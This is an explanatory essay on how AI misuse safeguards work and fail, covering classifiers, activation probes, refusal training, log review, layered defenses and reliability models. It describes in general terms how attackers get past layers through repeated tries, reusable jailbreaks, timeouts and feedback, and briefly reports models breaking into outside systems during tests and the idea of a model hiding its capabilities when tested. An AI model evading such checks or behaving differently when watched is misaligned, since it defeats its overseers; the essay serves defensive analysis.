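# How AI Safeguards Fail When They Depend on One Layer or When a Model Is Reached Through a Third Party

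## The safeguards around an AI model and the routes by which users reach it

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop people from getting its models to give harmful help or take harmful actions. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, defines them similarly but covers only technical measures. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that the same biology helps a model assist with both vaccines and pathogens, and that removing all of it from the training data would ruin the model for legitimate science. Developers therefore leave most of the dangerous knowledge in and try to control who can access it.

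In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a hypothetical developer might make that its safeguards are adequate. The developer is concerned about a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks, and they measure safeguards by how much time evading them would add and whether that delay would make the novice give up.

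When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had tougher opponents in mind, including criminals who could profit from cyberattacks and well-resourced groups seeking help with risky biology. It also conceded that it could probably never rule out every universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, and a universal one works on almost any question. Anthropic's stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, which a safeguard can help achieve even if it can be beaten.

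### Two requests on their way through a hosted system

Most of these safeguards sit outside the model. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which also includes the user interface, data connections and safety filters. When a developer hosts a model on machines it controls, every request and every answer has to pass through the rest of the system.

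Suppose two people open the developer's own app. An attacker asks for a program that will spread through a hospital's network and lock its files for ransom. The hospital's network administrator asks how to find and close the security holes that such programs use. Both requests go through roughly the system that Clymer and colleagues describe, plus some parts that real developers run.

Both need an account first. The hypothetical developer runs know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks make, for instance through the US government's sign-in service. The attacker has no record, so both get in. The check becomes useful later, if the developer bans the attacker, who then tries to come back under another name.

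The request next reaches the input classifier. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. A developer can make one quickly by instructing a general language model to look for harmful content, or it can train one for the purpose, which takes more work but usually costs less to run on heavy traffic. In the hypothetical system, the input classifier checks every request, rejects the harmful ones at once and logs the incident. It will most likely stop the attacker's request. In Fable 5, Anthropic passes a flagged request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, so the request does not have to end in a refusal.

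The classifier may also block the administrator's question, because her question shares most of its vocabulary with the attacker's. A classifier has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. Making the classifier stricter lowers the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. Anthropic chose to err on the strict side with Fable 5, and said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a share of sessions instead of requests and includes justified triggers as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive rate.

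If the classifier misses the attacker's request, the next safeguard is the model's refusal training. In this training, the developer shows the model examples of requests to decline and rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The trained model turns down most harmful requests. However, the Frontier Model Forum cautions that current methods of this kind change the model's surface behavior and leave its underlying capabilities in place, so a model that declines to write the ransomware could still be capable of writing it.

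Refusal training can treat users differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary, so that the model declines a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. An administrator in good standing gets an answer to a question that the model might refuse if something in her history had raised a flag.

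While the model works on a request, a probe can watch it from the inside. A model computes its answer through long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. Since the model has to compute them anyway, the probe adds little cost. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one that the company Reflection AI built for its model Beam. At each token, a word or piece of a word, the probe does the following:

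1. It takes the activations from selected depths of the model and compresses them into a shorter list of features.
2. It uses those features to update a running memory of the conversation, so that the score reflects earlier messages as well as the current word.
3. It computes a weighted sum of that memory and converts the sum into a harm score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score passes a threshold, it raises an alert, which can happen in the middle of a sentence.

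The score would rise as the attacker's request unfolds. If the model refuses, the score should fall so that the refusal gets through. To get this behavior, the team labeled separate passages of each conversation as harmful or safe. Earlier work often put one label on a whole turn or conversation.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a deliberately hard set of harmless conversations. A second language model reading the text caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor, the probe reduced the system's output by 0.6%. These results are good, but a service with millions of users could hardly operate with false alarms on 5% of ordinary traffic. The probe also learned from a language model's labels, so it may have picked up that model's mistakes.

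Developers have more often used probes as a first stage that needs little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this arrangement back to face-detection research from 2001, in which a simple test rejected the great majority of cases and passed the doubtful ones to a test that needed more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys how the large developers screen their traffic, Google DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pair does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe wrongly flags the administrator's question, the question only goes to Flash for a more careful check.

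The output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. In the hypothetical system it reads the request and the answer together, because how alarming a request looks doesn't reliably show whether the answer is harmful. If the model has begun to write the attacker's program, the classifier should block it and log a second incident, but it should let through a list of patches for the administrator. *Exstill* describes OpenAI's two-step screening for biological misuse of its GPT-5 thinking models, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response.

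The safeguards described so far act within seconds. Developers also keep logs and review them later, which lets them find patterns that no check on a single exchange would reveal, such as a harmful project split into many ordinary-looking questions. For Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, Anthropic requires all traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' services. It searches this traffic for new attacks and false positives, so if the administrator's question were blocked, it might lead to a better classifier. Human reviewers handle the ambiguous cases. They are harder to fool than software, at least for now, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

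Developers use what they find in the logs to ban accounts and fix weaknesses. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after human review. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. Every 24 hours it updates the model and the classifiers with the jailbreaks it has found. This schedule is idealized, but real developers make similar repairs. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The discovery of that technique had prompted US export controls on the model.

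### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by what they do to an attacker. In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, system safeguards prevent someone who already has access from getting harmful behavior out of the system. Access safeguards keep such people from reaching it at all. Maintenance safeguards make sure that the other two kinds go on working. The Frontier Model Forum sorts them by technique instead and has five categories. Matched against the parts of the hosted system, the two schemes line up roughly like this:

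| Part of the system | Institute's kind | Forum's category |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Access | Access control |
| Refusal training | System | Behavioral alignment |
| Input classifier, probe, output classifier | System | Detection and intervention |
| Review of logs | Maintenance | Detection and intervention |
| Bans | Access | Access control |
| Bounties and fixes | Maintenance | None of its own |

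Two of the Forum's categories cover measures that do not act on individual requests. Capability limitation takes place before the system exists, for example when a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data. Supporting ecosystem mitigations take place outside the system, for example when a developer helps others screen orders for synthetic DNA. Safeguards also need upkeep, because a classifier that worked in June may fail against a jailbreak from September, and someone has to be responsible for noticing. The Forum discusses patching but has no separate heading for upkeep, which makes the Institute's scheme more useful here.

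The AI Security Institute's later post *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* separates refusal training from the system safeguards and calls it a model-level safeguard. The distinction matters once a model is used outside its developer's app, because refusal training is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and goes wherever they go. The other parts on the request's path are software and staff around the model, and someone has to set them up again or connect to them each time the model is offered somewhere new.

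### Distribution channels and the companies along them

A distribution channel is a route by which users reach a model. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as any way a model could be distributed. Its examples include public release of the weights, a cloud provider's API, the full model on an open-source repository, and a fine-tuned or otherwise altered version from a third-party deployer. An API lets software, rather than a person using an app, send requests to a model. NIST leaves the list open, and the developer's own app also belongs on it.

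Several parties can stand between the model and the person typing. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A cloud host runs the model in its data centers and sells access to customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. A deployer builds a product, such as a coding tool or a customer-service assistant, on another company's model. NIST notes that the deployer's design choices, including any safeguards it adds, affect the risk. A reseller uses its own account to pass users' requests to a model, with or without permission. NIST's list of supply-chain actors, which runs from cloud providers to the general public, does not include resellers. The end user may not know which model is answering.

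Developers also offer trusted access, which gives users they have vetted a version of a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

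### Single points of failure

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure alone brings down the whole system. If a hospital's two backup generators both feed the wards through one switch, that switch is a single point of failure, and adding a third generator will not help. In a safeguarded AI system, a single point of failure is a component whose failure alone removes the protection. The usual remedy is defense in depth, which uses several layers of safeguards, each able to stop a harmful request that the others missed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically work this way. But counting layers can overstate the protection, just as counting the hospital's generators does. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, since parts that work correctly alone can still leave a gap in combination.

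This protection can fail when it depends on one safeguard, either because the developer built only one or because several layers share a weakness that defeats them all at once. It can also fail when users reach the model through a cloud platform, another company's product, a reseller or a trusted-access program that lacks some of the safeguards. The second failure often causes the first. If the classifiers, account check and log review are missing, the attacker who wanted ransomware only has to get past the model's refusal training.

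## Why a single safeguard is fragile

If the attacker who wants ransomware reaches the model by a route where only one safeguard still works, the remaining protection depends on which safeguard it is. Refusal training, classifiers, account checks and log review use different information, so they miss different things.

### What each safeguard misses

A model trained to refuse harmful requests relies on the text it receives. It can decline an open request for ransomware and take earlier messages in the conversation into account, but it can't check whether any of that text is true. If an attacker claims to run a hospital's network, the message may look just like the real administrator's. The model also has no record of what the same person asked yesterday from another account, unless the developer supplies one, as OpenAI does when it flags risky users for GPT-6 Astra. If refusal training is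 the only safeguard, one successful jailbreak gets the attacker the whole answer and nobody finds out. Models with downloadable weights come closest to this, because users can run them on their own machines. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

A classifier catches what its developer trained it to detect. Anthropic trains Fable 5's biology classifier on examples based on a written constitution, which describes what content to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier to block fewer harmless questions. A biology classifier doesn't protect against ransomware, which needs a separate classifier. Even within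 its subject, a classifier can miss harmful content that looks unlike its training examples, and it has little evidence to use when the harm depends on what the user plans to do with an ordinary answer. If the classifier is the only layer, its miss rate is the system's failure rate, and the model answers each missed request with full competence because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

Account checks have the opposite weakness. They consider who a user is and what that user has done before, but not what the user is asking for now. An attacker with no record passes, as does one using someone else's account, and if there is no other safeguard, either can then ask for anything. Bans based on past behavior can also be mistaken. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the appeals. That figure leaves out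 banned users who didn't appeal and attackers who kept their accounts.

Log review can expose an attacker who has got past the account check. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary posted on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attackers using compromised customer accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time. But this review comes after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026, tries to measure how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. That comparison is possible only after the attacker has received the help. If log review is the only safeguard, an attacker who wants ransomware can get it before losing the account.

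Reviewers also depend on what was recorded and how well they search it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. In these incidents the models acted without a malicious user, but a search for misuse can miss things in the same way.

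### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If a layer has a miss rate of *p*, it stops a single harmful request with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chances of the next. The layer then stops all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

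A miss rate of 1% sounds low, but over 100 tries it gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a safeguard's miss rate falls by 90%, an attacker needs about ten times as many tries to have the same chance of getting through. This helps much more against someone typing into an app than against someone who can send thousands of requests through an API with a short program.

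The formula can also work in the defender's favor. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic mainly for misbehavior by its models. ai.rud.is reports that the monitor checks only 0.2% of the traffic in one broad category. If it picks requests at random, the chance that it checks at least one is about 18% in a series of 100 and about 86% in a series of 1,000. Sampling at this rate could catch a long campaign but would almost certainly miss a single damaging request. The monitor also has to detect the problem in the requests it checks.

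Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, repeating a blocked request will never work. An average miss rate can also hide large differences between requests. Suppose a classifier always misses one of a hundred kinds of request and always catches the other 99. Its miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one kind at random and sticks with it has a 1% chance of success however many times he tries. Banning accounts after a few suspicious requests also limits *n*. These effects make the formula overestimate a clumsy attacker's chance of success. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt, so his chance of success rises as he goes and the formula can underestimate it.

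A reusable jailbreak changes the calculation much more. If an attacker needs answers to 20 harmful questions, and the only layer misses 1% of tries independently, each answer takes 100 tries on average and the whole project takes about 2,000. But if the first success, again after about 100 tries, reveals a jailbreak that works on all 20 questions, the other 19 answers take one try each, for a total of about 120. Anyone the attacker shares the jailbreak with needs only 20 tries. The 1% miss rate the developer measured beforehand no longer applies to anyone who has the jailbreak, and the damage then depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes it.

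### Single points of failure in systems that look layered

In 2026, Anthropic discovered a hidden single point of failure in its own operations. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. It had classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons and a way to record what they flagged for later review. But a single setting, intended only for internal use, turned off both the blocking and the recording on the contractors' platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. The vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked the means to screen out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

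The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the failure produced no warning. If it had turned off only the blocking, the log of flagged requests would have kept growing, and someone might have asked why none of them had been stopped.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful had potential dual uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is reasonable, since serious help with a weapon would probably take many exchanges. Still, the staff's finding depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic also concluded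 that similar problems it doesn't know about had become more likely.

Timeouts can create a less obvious single point of failure. Under heavy traffic, a classifier may not reach a verdict before the system's deadline, so designers must decide what happens to the request. A system that fails open lets the request through without a verdict, which keeps the service running but leaves requests unchecked when the classifier is overloaded. One that fails closed holds the request back, so the protection remains but users lose service whenever the classifier is down.

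If a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests when it finishes, but times out on 0.5% of all requests and then fails open, about 0.6% of harmful requests get past it (0.5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 99.5%). That is six times the miss rate its developer would measure in a test that waits for every verdict. An attacker who can cause more timeouts can get more harmful requests through. As a compromise, a developer with several models could send requests that have no verdict yet to a weaker model, as Fable 5 already does with flagged requests.

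The third hidden weakness appears when a developer uses one model both to answer requests and to judge them. This is easy to build, because the developer only has to give the model a second set of instructions. The judge may even do better than the answering model, since it has a narrower task and can check the finished answer. But both copies have the same training and usually the same gaps, so a disguised harmful request that gets past the first may also get past the second. Wording that manipulates the first copy may also manipulate the judge, which has to read it too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail for one shared reason. Using a closely related model as the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's search of the contractors' messages carries some of this risk, since it used one Claude model to look for requests that might have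 got past other Claude models.

### The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested whether the safeguards on ordinary chatbots would stop someone planning an attack. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO picked the four most popular platforms as of April, based on usage statistics. It then randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, and presented the results by letter.

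All four platforms produced feasible plans, including specific targets, locations, times and methods. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16 and released to the public on November 18, reports that each platform took less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff judged the plans' viability through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The platforms combined existing information into workable plans within hours, when GAO would have expected this to take weeks or months.

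GAO's prompts triggered at least some safeguards in every case, and the responses included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The testers still got around the safeguards with common bypassing techniques. The systems detected a problem but failed to stop a persistent user. A suspension, for instance, does little if the same person can carry on from another account.

The tests are limited evidence. GAO tried only one scenario on each platform, so the results can't be used to rank the four, and one success per platform isn't enough to estimate a success rate. GAO also ran the tests before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its stricter classifiers, and the scenarios didn't include biological weapons, where developers have put much of their effort. Still, the results fit what GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had concluded the previous December, that no current generative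 AI system was immune to misuse even with safeguards in place.

### The AI Security Institute's testing record

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tested. It also reports that, for certain kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. Davies gave a similar comparison, in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Computer Weekly reports that, over multiple generations of models, the time the Institute's testers needed to find universal jailbreaks also rose, from minutes to several hours.

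The improvement is uneven. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Breaking the latest models took about 30 minutes for some providers and about 5 hours for others. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not much harder to break. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate engineering work on a subset of misuse requests. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a model to be safer just because it is more capable, or expect work on biological misuse to carry over to everything else.

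These hours are hard to convert into the time a real attacker would need. The AI Security Institute employs specialists, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public tools and details of the safeguards. An outsider would probably need longer, and a novice much longer. But seven hours is one working day, and once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it.

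For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organization FAR.AI later tested how much money it would take to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its researchers did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, about a hundredth of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allowed their hypothetical novice. Strong safeguards on two models are less reassuring if an attacker can get adequate help from a third.

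### Safety that depends on limited capabilities

Protection can also depend on a single condition that isn't a safeguard. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report provides an example, though it concerns misalignment, in which a model itself acts against its developer's intentions. The review did not assess misuse by users.

Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for its models as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They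 describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic's own argument depends on the same condition. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to plan or act without giving themselves away. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. He also questions the evidence, which comes largely from tests in which models do badly at hiding their reasoning and actions, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test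 and change its behavior. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models get larger.

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its intentions. Limited capability is therefore good protection while it lasts, but developers are working to make models more capable. Anthropic already has an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

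## How much protection additional layers add

To avoid depending on one safeguard, a developer can put several in a row, an approach called defense in depth. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) traces the idea to military strategy. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) quotes the US nuclear regulator's version, in which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

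Many people picture layered protection using the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes each protection as a slice of cheese whose holes are the conditions under which it fails. Normally an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. How much an extra slice helps therefore depends on where its holes are, which a developer has to measure or assume.

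### The product rule

The simplest assumption is that layers fail independently. The share of harmful requests that passes all of them is then the product of their miss rates:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 harmful requests through three layers, and each layer misses 10% of the requests that reach it. The first lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. Together the three layers miss 0.1% of the requests. To match that, a single layer would need a miss rate a hundred times lower than any of the three.

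The layers don't have to be equally good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model refuses 60% of one kind of attack, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. Together they let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of these attacks.

Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that the second layer misses 10% of the requests that got past the first, just as it misses 10% of all harmful requests. But requests that get past the first layer tend to be harder to recognize than most, and whatever makes them hard to recognize may get them past the second layer too.

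Some layers also cannot catch certain attacks. If the harmful instruction is in a document that the model looks up while answering, an input classifier that checks only the user's message never receives it. In the example from Darapaneni and colleagues, adding the input classifier lowers the success rate of such attacks only from 80% to 76%. A developer who multiplied 80% by the classifier's 30% miss rate for ordinary attacks would expect 24%.

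### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple correction for shared causes, the beta-factor model. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines β as the probability that, when one component fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. For three layers with the same miss rate, the model gives

*P* = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)³

Here *q* is the miss rate of each layer on its own. The term β*q* is the part of that rate due to common causes, which make all three layers miss the same request, so it is counted once. The rest, (1 − β)*q*, comes from misses specific to each layer. This term is cubed because all three layers have to miss the same request independently.

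Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of the time (*q* = 10%), and 10% of those misses have a cause common to all three (β = 10%). The common causes make all three layers miss together 1% of the time. Their independent misses coincide 9% cubed, or about 0.07%, of the time. The total is about 1.07%, roughly eleven times the 0.1% given by the product rule, even though nine tenths of each layer's misses are independent.

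| Layers, each missing 10% | Independent | β = 10% | β = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 4.36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 4.02% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 4.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 4.00% |

The second layer greatly reduces the total failure probability in every column. Further layers only bring it closer to β*q*, the floor set by common causes. Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, reports in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability when common causes are significant.

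According to Jones, common causes typically account for 10% of all failures in engineered systems, and Littlewood cites values for this share, β, between 7% and 40%. Those figures come from engineering, so 10% is only an assumption for AI safeguards, and it may be far too low for safeguards that resemble each other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of AI judges that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. In one pair, each judge missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, which corresponds to a β of about 46%.

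If β is 10%, a developer with three layers gains almost nothing from a fourth. Halving β would cut the combined miss rate from 1.07% to about 0.59%, and halving every layer's miss rate would cut it to about 0.51%. The 0.51% figure assumes that β stays the same as the layers improve, which Littlewood doubts. Ordinary testing may remove the weaknesses unique to each layer but leave the shared ones. If each layer's miss rate fell from 10% to 5% in that way, the shared 1% would remain, β would rise to 20%, and the combined miss rate would still be about 1.01%.

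### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. Software engineers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the versions fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong at the same time.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of that assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference but could not discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed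 200 randomly generated tests.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed. Six programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests.

However, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two programs failed in 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed in two of those tests. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 tests in which at least two programs failed. They rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

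The students had not copied from each other, but students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

These were small programs for one application, mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works. They answered objections from the method's supporters in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Language models have since made it much cheaper to write many versions, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026)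 observes, and this has made the method attractive again. But if one model writes all the versions, they have even more in common than the students' programs did.

### Why layers miss the same requests

Two layers can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Littlewood explains this with a pair of identical cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In software, difficult inputs have the same effect.

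Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognize and each layer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 55% of those. The average miss rate is still 10%. Suppose also that, on any given request, the three layers' errors are independent. The share that passes all three is

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 1.7%

This is about seventeen times the 0.1% from the product rule, and almost all the requests that get through are hard ones. A developer who measured only average miss rates would not anticipate this problem.

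Other correlations come from the way developers build and run the layers. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, separates the root cause of a failure, which explains why a component failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Looking for coupling factors, he writes, is the same as looking for similarities. In AI safeguards there are many to find:

- Developers may train several classifiers on the same examples. If the examples lack some form of harmful request, all the classifiers may miss it.
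- A classifier may have the same base model as the model it guards, which causes the same trouble as a model judging its own answers.
- All the layers may use one definition of harm. If the policy leaves out a dangerous topic, every layer can work exactly as designed and still let it through. Tests based on the same policy won't count this as a miss.
- The layers may have the same language gap. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If the input classifier can't interpret it, the output classifier probably can't either.
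- Several layers may judge the same narrow evidence, such as a single conversation.
- The layers may depend on the same software or staff, as Anthropic's classifiers and their logs depended on one setting on its contractors' platforms.

It can be hard to tell which of these is responsible. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) suspected that safeguards around the same model would fail together because they share that model. In their experiment, they found shared failures but could not trace them to the common model, partly because the difficulty of the requests explained so much.

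Developers can reduce correlation by deliberately making layers different. Littlewood calls this forced diversity and shows that, in theory, such layers can miss less than independent ones would. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks, all in long conversations, and another misses 10%, all in short ones. Together they miss nothing, while the product rule predicts 1%. Real safeguards are unlikely to complement each other so completely, but a mediocre layer can still be worth adding if it uses different evidence. For example, an account check can stop a banned user whose request passes every classifier.

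For two layers, the whole range fits into one formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed use:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation ρ measures how far the two layers tend to miss the same requests. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the product rule. If each layer misses 10%, the share that gets past both is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 lets through 5.5%. That is much worse than 1%, but about half of what one layer would let through. A second layer helps as long as it stops anything that the first one misses.

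### What an attacker changes

All these totals are averages over a set of harmful requests, but an attacker doesn't pick requests at random from the developer's test set. In the example above, an attacker who sends only hard requests gets about 17% of them through, ten times the average. If he finds one that all three layers always miss, he can send only that request and succeed every time.

An attacker keeps changing a request until every layer misses it, so his search is a common cause of the layers' failures. A β estimated from equipment failures can't account for this, because equipment doesn't fail deliberately. Yang therefore warns against relying on figures measured without such an attacker.

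Feedback can help an attacker even if the layers are independent. A lock with three ten-digit wheels has 1,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, an attacker facing three independent layers with miss rates of 10% should need about 1,000 blind tries on average. If he could see which layer had stopped him, and solve each one without undoing his earlier progress, he would need only about 30, because the tries needed for each layer would add instead of multiplying. Developers therefore have a reason not to reveal which layer blocked a request, although honest users would like to know.

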